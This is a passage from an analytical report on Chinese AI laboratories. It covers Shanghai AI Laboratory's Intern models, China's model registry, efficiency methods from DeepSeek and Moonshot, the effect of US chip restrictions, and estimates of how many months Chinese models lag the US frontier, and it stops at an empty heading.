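Shanghai AI Laboratory has been the most productive of the state-linked institutes. Its InternLM series began in June 2023 with a model of 104 billion parameters. The first version it released openly, with 7 billion parameters, followed in July. For Intern-S1, in 2025, the laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, added components for reading images, molecular formulas and measurements over time, and continued pre-training on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific (Intern-S1 Team, 2025). Scientific text is rare on the web, so the team used software agents to find and filter it, which raised the share of relevant material in the chosen fields from about 2% to over 50%. The finished model has 241 billion parameters,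 28 billion of them active.

Intern-S1-Pro, from March 2026, is four times larger than Intern-S1, with a trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Intern-S1-Pro*) made it by copying and expanding Intern-S1's expert blocks, so it also descends from Qwen. They then trained it on another 6 trillion tokens.

The team's main engineering problem was that work was spread unevenly across chips. A mixture-of-experts model normally sends each token to the eight highest-scoring blocks, and if many of these are on the same chip, the other chips are left idle. The team divided the blocks into eight groups, one per chip, and sent each token to the highest-scoring block in each group, which gives every chip the same load. With this and other changes, training was only about 20% less efficient than it was for the much smaller Intern-S1.

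The table shows some of the laboratory's own scores for Intern-S1-Pro beside two private models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 53.5 | 36.6 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 60.0 | 49.7 |
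| MSEarth-MCQ | Earth science | 65.2 | 61.9 | 52.7 |
| SFE | Scientific images | 52.7 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 86.6 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 96.1 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.3 | 85.0 | 72.0 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer-service agents | 80.9 | 76.8 | 57.4 |

Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on eight of nine science tests, but lower on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. I am cautious about the largest gaps because the laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro on the data set that accompanies Biology-Instructions, so its score of 52.5 on that test, against 10.7 for Kimi K2.5, partly measures familiarity with the task. The two models scored within four points of each other on earth science and scientific images.

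The laboratory has released models quickly since then. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter model from August for multi-step scientific work that uses tools. It lists reliability over long tasks as one area that still needs improvement. In November the laboratory published a technical report on Sage S2.1 Flash, a general-purpose agent model with the best results on four agent benchmarks, according to 网易's *上海AI Lab开源Sage S2.1 Flash技术报告* (2026).

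Starting from a private company's open weights has become common among public institutions. China Science Daily's *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026) lists six recent additions to the model library of China's national supercomputing network:

- Shanghai AI Laboratory built Atria Dawn Preview, an agent model for research and engineering, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It had the top score on five of 16 benchmarks.
- Nex-AGI, a project that the Shanghai Innovation Institute started, built the largest of its Nex-N2.5 models on the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro.
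- The developers of Zidong Taichu used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as the language component of their latest model. When the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced Zidong Taichu in 2021, it was a 100-billion-parameter model of the academy's own.

The same report covers a new China Telecom model, Xing4.0-29B-A4B, from the family that the company has also released under the name TeleChat. It has 29 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active, and can take in 256,000 tokens at once. China Telecom designed it for agents that plan and use tools, but it is much smaller than the trillion-parameter models that lead the Chinese rankings. A small model can suit a company that has to serve many customers cheaply.

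### What the government's model registry shows

Since 2023, developers have had to file generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public in China. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025. One set of records covers models that an organisation trained, fine-tuned or merely deployed. The other covers specific functions, such as generating video or speech.

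Private companies have filed the most models in every year since 2023, both as developers and as users of other developers' models. State-owned enterprises are the most active public bodies. Inspur has seven registered models, China Telecom has five and China Mobile has three. Universities, public research institutes, government offices and state media have also registered models, often for a narrow purpose. For example, Tongji University's civil engineers have CivilGPT, and a government information centre in Guangxi has a model for Chinese and South-East Asian law. Public hospitals have launched five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks have launched seven customer-service assistants.

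These counts show who offers AI to the Chinese public but are almost no use for measuring capability. The registry generally records families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Judged by these counts, Inspur would be seven times as productive as DeepSeek. A fine-tuned copy of someone else's model can count as much as one trained from scratch. The registry omits models for internal, military or overseas use, and its dates are late because approval usually takes two to five months.

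Local subsidies also inflate the number of filings. Dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about US$70,000 to US$715,000) for each one, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For this reason, Qian warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation.

Qian also concludes that state-affiliated bodies are mostly building infrastructure and applications rather than competing at the frontier. Many of the registry's entries have narrow purposes, which supports this conclusion. But the registry lists only public services, so it cannot show how much an institute spends on unreleased research or what it is trying to achieve.

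### How researchers and their work moved into companies

Universities have contributed more to China's leading models through people than through models of their own. The clearest case is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The GLM-130B paper has authors from both Tsinghua and Zhipu. Its two lead authors did part of the work as interns at the company, and Tang Jie was the corresponding author. Public data, a university group and a young company all contributed to GLM-130B, so the academic and private work are hard to separate. The company's models still carry the GLM name, and two of them led the open-weight rankings in 2026.

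Moonshot is linked to Tsinghua through its founder, Yang Zhilin, who studied there and co-authored the first GLM paper in 2021. Yang had earlier co-founded Recurrent AI, one of the developers of PanGu-α. People who had worked on these early projects founded both Moonshot and Z.ai, although Moonshot is not a university spin-out in the sense used here. Together, the two companies made six of the seven models that have led the Intelligence Index.

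Founders of Chinese AI companies came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, as well as from public institutions. Kai-Fu Lee, the laboratory's first director, later founded 01.AI, and Jiang Daxin, a former researcher there, founded StepFun. Zhang Hongjiang helped to set up the laboratory and was later the founding chairman of BAAI. The laboratory also worked with Chinese universities. For example, it developed the image and video model NÜWA with Peking University in 2021.

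Careers like these are limited evidence of Tsinghua's influence, because the university admits many of China's strongest students and some of them would have founded AI companies wherever they had studied. The evidence for Z.ai is stronger because a specific model, its code and several of its authors connect the university to the company.

### Do model rankings understate these institutes?

The rankings may understate what these institutes produce, because the institutes have other aims, namely science, infrastructure and public goods. The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented version 2.0 of its ScienceOne Omni model, launched in July 2026, as a dedicated foundation for scientific tasks, according to Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026). The Intern-S1 Team found that open models had improved quickly at mathematics and general questions but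 hardly at all on three chemistry and materials tests. Closing that gap would not improve a developer's place in a general ranking. BAAI also gets no credit in such a ranking when another developer trains on its data, and Peng Cheng Laboratory gets none when Baidu uses its chips.

But the reply fits some institutions and periods better than others. In 2021 BAAI was plainly trying to lead. Its chairman described WuDao as an attempt to "create the biggest, most powerful AI model possible", and Ding and Xiao considered BAAI China's most ambitious effort explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. The emphasis on science and tools grew later, so it may be partly a response to falling behind. The telecom operators' language models are not mainly scientific, and Shanghai AI Laboratory presents Sage S2.1 Flash as a general-purpose agent.

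Science and general capability may also be hard to separate. Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro with a smaller, biology-only model trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52 across 21 tasks and the specialist averaged 39, but the team had also rewritten the data to read more fluently, which may explain some of the difference. If a stronger general model is usually a better starting point for science, public institutes have good reason to build on the best open weights from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and their scientific results will depend partly on what those companies choose to release.

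## Which technical advances came from Chinese laboratories?

Since 2024, DeepSeek has published most of the best-known Chinese methods for building language models, and Moonshot has published several others. Nearly all of them reduce arithmetic, memory use or communication between chips, and most improve on an idea that began elsewhere. Unless stated otherwise, the savings below are the developers' own figures.

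### Cheaper training: small experts and 8-bit numbers

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991, and Google applied it to very large language networks in 2020 with GShard. Many later models had only 8 or 16 parallel blocks, called experts, in each layer. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that with so few experts, each one has to cover unrelated subjects, and several end up learning the same common knowledge.

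DeepSeekMoE makes two changes to the standard mixture-of-experts design. It splits each expert into smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, which gives the router far more combinations to choose from for the same amount of computation. Picking 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while picking 8 out of 64 quarter-sized experts allows about 4.4 billion. The design also keeps a few shared experts always active to hold common knowledge, an idea the paper credits to earlier engineering work by Rajbhandari and colleagues.

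A 16-billion-parameter model of this kind matched DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. Any mixture of experts would provide much of that saving. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the new design. In it, a 2-billion-parameter version matched a GShard model with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. Like any mixture of experts, the design reduces computation but not memory use.

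To spread work evenly across chips, developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their output counts.

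V3's training also used 8-bit numbers for most of its arithmetic, where 16 bits had been usual. This halves the memory for each number and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range of sizes. If one value in a group is unusually large, the software must scale the whole group down to fit, and the small values lose most of their detail.

DeepSeek scales numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Each group is either 128 intermediate results or a block of 128 by 128 parameters. The team also had to work around a weakness in Nvidia's H800 chips, which keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The software therefore moves the running total into a more precise 32-bit format after every 128 products. Sensitive parts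 of the model, including attention and the choice of experts, stay in higher precision.

In trials on two smaller models, the training error at 8-bit precision stayed within 0.25% of that at 16-bit precision. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no open large model had used it before V3. Companies that keep their methods secret may have used it earlier.

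### Cheaper long inputs: latent and sparse attention

When a language model produces a token, its attention layers compare that token with the earlier ones. Each layer has many parallel "heads", and each head needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The software stores these lists in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the length of the input and often limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

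Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, stores one short list per token in each layer. A learned matrix compresses the token's data into this list, and other learned matrices can recover the keys and values for all the heads from it. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and every key or value contains 128 numbers of two bytes. If each head stored its own keys and values, one token would need:

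128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 lists × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.0 million bytes

The compressed list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position:

(512 + 64) numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

Compression makes the cache about 57 times smaller. For an input of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of about 512, which is more than six H800 chips can hold.

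This comparison overstates V3's advantage, because in most large models groups of heads now share one set of keys and values rather than each head storing its own. The table compares V3 with two such models and with DeepSeek's later designs.

| Model | How it saves attention memory | Memory per token |
|---|---|---|
| V3 with ordinary attention (hypothetical) | It does not | 4,000 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Groups of heads share keys and values | 516 KB |
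| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | Groups of heads share keys and values | 328 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Merges neighbouring tokens | About 3.6 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Also shares the cache between layers and stores it in 4 bits | 0.89 KB |

V3 needs 4.7 times less memory than Qwen2.5-72B and 7.3 times less than Llama. Some of this saving comes from V3 having fewer layers than either model, but the saving per layer is still about 3.6 times in both cases. The last two rows leave out a small, fixed amount of memory for the most recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a 437-fold reduction since the company's first model.

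Even with a smaller cache, the model still has to compare many pairs of tokens. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of the input makes the number of comparisons about four times as large. Sparse attention reduces this number by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. The idea is several years old, and older versions such as Longformer used fixed patterns, for example a window of recent tokens. DeepSeek's first design, described in *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), learned which parts of the text to select, and the team used it from the start of a model's pre-training.

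The later DeepSeek Sparse Attention can be added to an existing model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the "lightning indexer", that gives every earlier token s a relevance score for the current token t:

I(t,s) = Σ w × max(0, q · k)

Here k is a short key for the earlier token. Each of the indexer's few heads has its own query q and weight w, which depend on the current token, and the formula adds up the heads' results. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of the text at the end of a 128,000-token input.

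DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the model's ordinary attention. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to attending to less text. The new version performed about as well as its predecessor and scored four points higher on one independent test of long inputs.

The indexer still has to scan the whole input, although it does so with relatively little computation. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that on long inputs this scan, rather than the attention that follows, takes up most of the time. V4 shortens the scan by merging neighbouring tokens before the indexer selects among them. *LeanSparse* (2026) explains that in V4-Flash, the layers that do this alternate with layers that compress the text much more heavily but read all of it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token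 and 10% of its cache on a million-token input. The benefit would be much smaller on short inputs.

### Cheaper reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves memory in post-training. It is a simpler version of proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI introduced in 2017. The older method trains a second model, often about as large as the one being improved, to predict how well an answer will score. If the answer scores higher than predicted, training makes that answer more likely.

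*DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced the second model with a simple average. The model answers the same question many times, 64 in the original experiment, and each answer receives a reward r. The software then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model tries a problem five times and gets one answer right, earning a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

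According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves memory by keeping two copies of the model where the older method needs three. In exchange, it usually needs more answers per question. DeepSeek has since changed the formula, and V3.2 no longer divides by the standard deviation.

### Moonshot's optimiser and 4-bit models

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, the standard optimiser, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters together. A few strong patterns can dominate an ordinary update. Muon gives them all roughly equal strength, so the model also learns from the weaker ones.

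Moonshot adapted the Muon optimiser for large models in 2025. It added weight decay, which gradually shrinks parameters to stop them growing out of control, and rescaled the updates so that settings tuned for AdamW still worked. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW, though much of that saving came from Jordan's original method. It later added QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce attention scores when those scores grow too large.

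Moonshot used 4-bit training for Kimi K2 Thinking. Storing a trillion parameters in 4 bits each takes about 500 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 in 16 bits, but each number can take only 16 values. Developers had often rounded models after training, which can make them less accurate. Moonshot instead rounded the experts' parameters during post-training. The software calculated answers with the rounded values but applied corrections to more precise copies, so the model adapted to the rounding.

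Moonshot reported that post-training with 4-bit experts roughly doubled the speed of output. OpenAI had done the same kind of post-training on its open-weight gpt-oss models three months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 also has 4-bit experts, but current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply 8-bit numbers together.

Kimi K3 uses two newer Moonshot methods. Kimi Delta Attention, used in three out of four attention layers, replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the model selectively overwrites as it processes the input. In an experimental model from 2025, Kimi Delta Attention cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster for million-token inputs, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The other method, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments,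 it matched the usual design with 20% less training compute.

### Which methods have other laboratories adopted?

When a developer builds a rival's method into its flagship model, it risks an expensive training run on that method. Adoption by rivals is therefore better evidence of a method's value than the inventor's own figures, and it also reveals contributions that model rankings miss.

| Method | Introduced by | Examples of later use |
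|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | DeepSeek with Peking, Tsinghua and Nanjing universities | Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | Moonshot's Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek | Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral |
| Changes to Muon | Moonshot | DeepSeek V4 |

DeepSeek and Moonshot have borrowed from each other. Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek's latent attention, and according to its V4 report, DeepSeek follows Moonshot in applying weight decay and rescaling Muon's updates. DeepSeek left out Moonshot's QK-Clip because its own attention design already keeps attention scores from growing too large. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which led the open-weight rankings in June 2026, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. Meituan seems to have modified that design. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) cites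 it and proposes a different way of indexing the text.

The clearest foreign adopter is Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal too little about their models for outsiders to tell whether they use these methods. Convenience may also explain some of the adoption, because models with a similar design can reuse existing software for running DeepSeek's models. The table omits 8-bit training because its spread is hard to credit to DeepSeek. Nvidia was already promoting 8-bit formats and building support for finer scaling into its next chips.

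Universities do better on this measure than in the model rankings, where they have no clear lead. Dai held positions at DeepSeek and Peking University, and the DeepSeekMoE paper lists other authors from Tsinghua and Peking. Because joint projects count for every partner, academic laboratories share the credit for one of the most widely used designs. Researchers at Peking University also started TileLang, a programming language that DeepSeek used to write much of V4's low-level chip code.

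No method from a state-linked institute appears to have spread as far as those in the table. Rotary position embedding, an older method from 2021, has probably spread further, but it came from a private company, Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen. The method encodes a token's position by rotating the numbers in its queries and keys. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's models all use it.

### Did chip restrictions cause this work?

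In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Many argue that the resulting scarcity forced Chinese laboratories to become efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in research papers.

They collected AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "quantization", "low latency" and "GPU-hours". This gave six topics: compression, cheap fine-tuning, fast inference, training compute, memory, and running models on small devices. For each topic and quarter, they calculated how far the difference between China and the United States had moved since the third quarter of 2022:

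(China − US, this quarter) − (China − US, third quarter of 2022)

The difference moved in China's favour after the restrictions, including in compression, efficient fine-tuning, fast inference and small devices. Jin and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim to have shown that the restrictions caused the change.

Even the association is hard to interpret, because the formula compares numbers of papers rather than shares. Suppose each country published 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 10% of them on efficiency, and China then doubled its total while keeping the same share on efficiency. The measure would rise by 100 papers even though Chinese researchers were no more interested in efficiency than before. This matters because Jin and colleagues also report that China's AI output grew much faster than America's.

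Their count includes each author of a paper separately, so a trend towards larger teams would raise it too. The confidence intervals are calculated as if these entries were independent, which probably makes them too narrow. The data begin three quarters before the restrictions, which is too short a time to establish the earlier trend. ChatGPT came out weeks after the restrictions and greatly increased interest everywhere in running and fine-tuning language models.

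Jin and colleagues also studied how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub around four US policy events. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the group they associate with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group. But they sorted activity by time of day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the first group must include many people in other countries. The analysis also measures interest in open software rather than efficiency.

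DeepSeek's engineering papers are stronger evidence, because they explain why the team made its choices. Nvidia built the H800 chip to comply with the American rules, and cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek therefore avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips during training. Links between servers were slower still, so V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers. Another technique, DualPipe, lets the chips communicate while they calculate. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4 after redesigning how it divides the work.

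The restrictions clearly influenced this part of the design. The evidence for their influence is weaker for latent attention, small experts and GRPO, because these save resources that every developer needs. American researchers also worked on efficiency without chip restrictions, as GShard and Muon show.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that plentiful compute has been more productive than scarcity. It accepts that a shortage can push laboratories to try risky ideas for saving compute, and praises latent attention and GRPO. But it points out that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most notable innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and some discoveries only pay off at large scale.

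Epoch AI chose its examples well, but they reflect its judgement of which innovations matter most, not a systematic count. A shortage of chips could also affect what laboratories work on more than how important their discoveries are, since a laboratory with few chips has good reason to study memory and communication. But scarcity alone cannot explain who succeeded. Universities usually have far less compute than DeepSeek, yet most of the methods in the table came from companies that had the resources to test them on large models.

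## How far are the leading Chinese models from the world frontier?

On most broad measures, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. On some narrower measures, they were within two or three months. This capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. To calculate it, analysts place all the models on a single scale and convert a difference on that scale into time. Their choices in doing so explain much of the disagreement between estimates.

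### How scores on many tests become one scale

A simple average of test scores works badly over several years, because old tests become too easy and few models have taken all of them. Item response theory, the method behind CAISI's ranking, avoids both problems. Its logistic formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success p divided by the chance of failure. For a model with capability θ and a task with difficulty δ:

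p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model one unit higher solves it 73% of the time.

Because the software fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, it can compare two models that were never run on the same test, provided results from other models connect them. For example, if model B has five times model A's odds of success on the tasks in an old test, and model C has twice B's odds on the tasks in a new one, the method gives C ten times A's odds on any task.

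Epoch AI's index uses the same logistic, or S-shaped, curve, but fits it to a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than to single tasks. It also gives each benchmark a slope, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50%, and a is the slope. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well, but Epoch AI expects the best models to reach its maximum score quickly. CAISI uses the simpler version, which assumes every task separates strong and weak models equally well, because it found that this predicted results well.

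Both methods use only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

### What a gap in points means

The arbitrary zero undermines one of the most quoted figures on this subject, the 2.7% gap on Arena in March 2026, which Caixin took from Stanford's AI Index and reported as near-parity. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 had about 1,464. By Arena's formula, a lead of 39 points gives the leader this share of comparisons:

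1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between the scores depends on where Arena's scale starts. If it had started 1,000 points lower, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%, but voters' preferences would be the same. The AI Index's earlier figure has the same flaw. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, a gap of about six points, which means voters would prefer o1 about 51% of the time. So the American lead on Arena was larger in March 2026 than a year earlier.

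Percentages of tasks solved have a real zero, but they can also mislead. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro's score is about 6% lower, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Financial analysts and newspapers often report gaps of this kind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at a record-low 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a new record low of around 3%. Nobody can convert these percentages into months of lag without knowing how hard the underlying tests are.

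CAISI's points have a clearer meaning. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro a score of 800, a gap of 460 points:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

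A ratio of 14 sounds much larger than the gaps in the models' test scores, partly because most tests mix easy tasks with very hard ones. If the weaker model had odds of success of 100 to 1 on half the tasks in a test and 1 to 100 on the rest, it would score 50%. A model with 14 times its odds on every task would score only 56%, because it can hardly improve on the easy half and still fails most of the hard half.

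### From points to months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag between the two dates averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

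In a newer Epoch AI estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points from January to May 2026. This is a reasonable guide to China's position because the highest-scoring open-weight models in that period, such as Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, were Chinese.

Those two numbers do not fit together well. The world frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so an eight-point gap should take nearly seven months to close. The lower figure is mainly due to a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. Requiring the open model to have the higher actual score raises the lag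 to six months, which is probably the better figure to compare with other estimates.

The measured lag also depends on which model is used for comparison, because developers release models in steps. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 153.5. K2.6 was five months behind when compared with Gemini 3 Pro, the model just above it, but eight months behind when compared with GPT-5.

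CAISI draws a straight trend line through the record-setting models of the US and of China, then compares the two lines. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. It also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

A change in the tests may explain part of the improvement from eight months to six. The April evaluation included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, but the evaluation of GLM-5.2 left it out.

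### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. It came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leader, on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

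Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 applied Epoch AI's method to early benchmark results and estimated a score of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. This implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months if measured between trend lines. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged the lag to be at least four months and most likely six.

Government testers examined only K3's ability to attack computer systems, where it was clearly behind. In one test from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to break into a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so for about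 20 of the flaws.

### Why the estimates disagree

The same model can be two months behind the frontier on one measure and eight months behind on another. In the table, the Intelligence Index lags for the first two models come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and both figures for K3 come from scaling01.

| Chinese model | Lag on an item response scale | Lag on the Intelligence Index |
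|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months (CAISI) | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (CAISI) | 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch's method) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier, which is close to the result in the right-hand column. CAISI's scores for individual tests help explain the difference.

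| Benchmark | Subject | Public tasks? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software faults | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
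| PortBench | Translating programs | No | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Yes | 71% | 32% |

The two tests with unpublished tasks have gaps of 33 and 34 percentage points, while six of the seven public tests have gaps of seven points or less. This pattern would be expected if DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, or if questions from those tests had leaked into its training data. Epoch AI also notes evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers may optimise more aggressively for public ones.

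But secrecy cannot fully explain the pattern, because the largest gap is on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. The mathematics tests could not have shown a large gap in any case, since both models solve nearly every problem. The tests' difficulty and subject must also explain some of the pattern.

Kimi K3's ranking also depends on which subjects are tested. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or very long inputs. K3 was strong at website design and among the best models at writing fast code for AI chips. But it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch AI's preliminary results for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

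The overall lag is an average, so it depends on which subjects are included and how they are weighted. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index in July, and Chinese developers had improved quickly in these areas. CAISI chose to weight subjects equally. It found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall but only four in cybersecurity, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

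### Is CAISI a fair judge?

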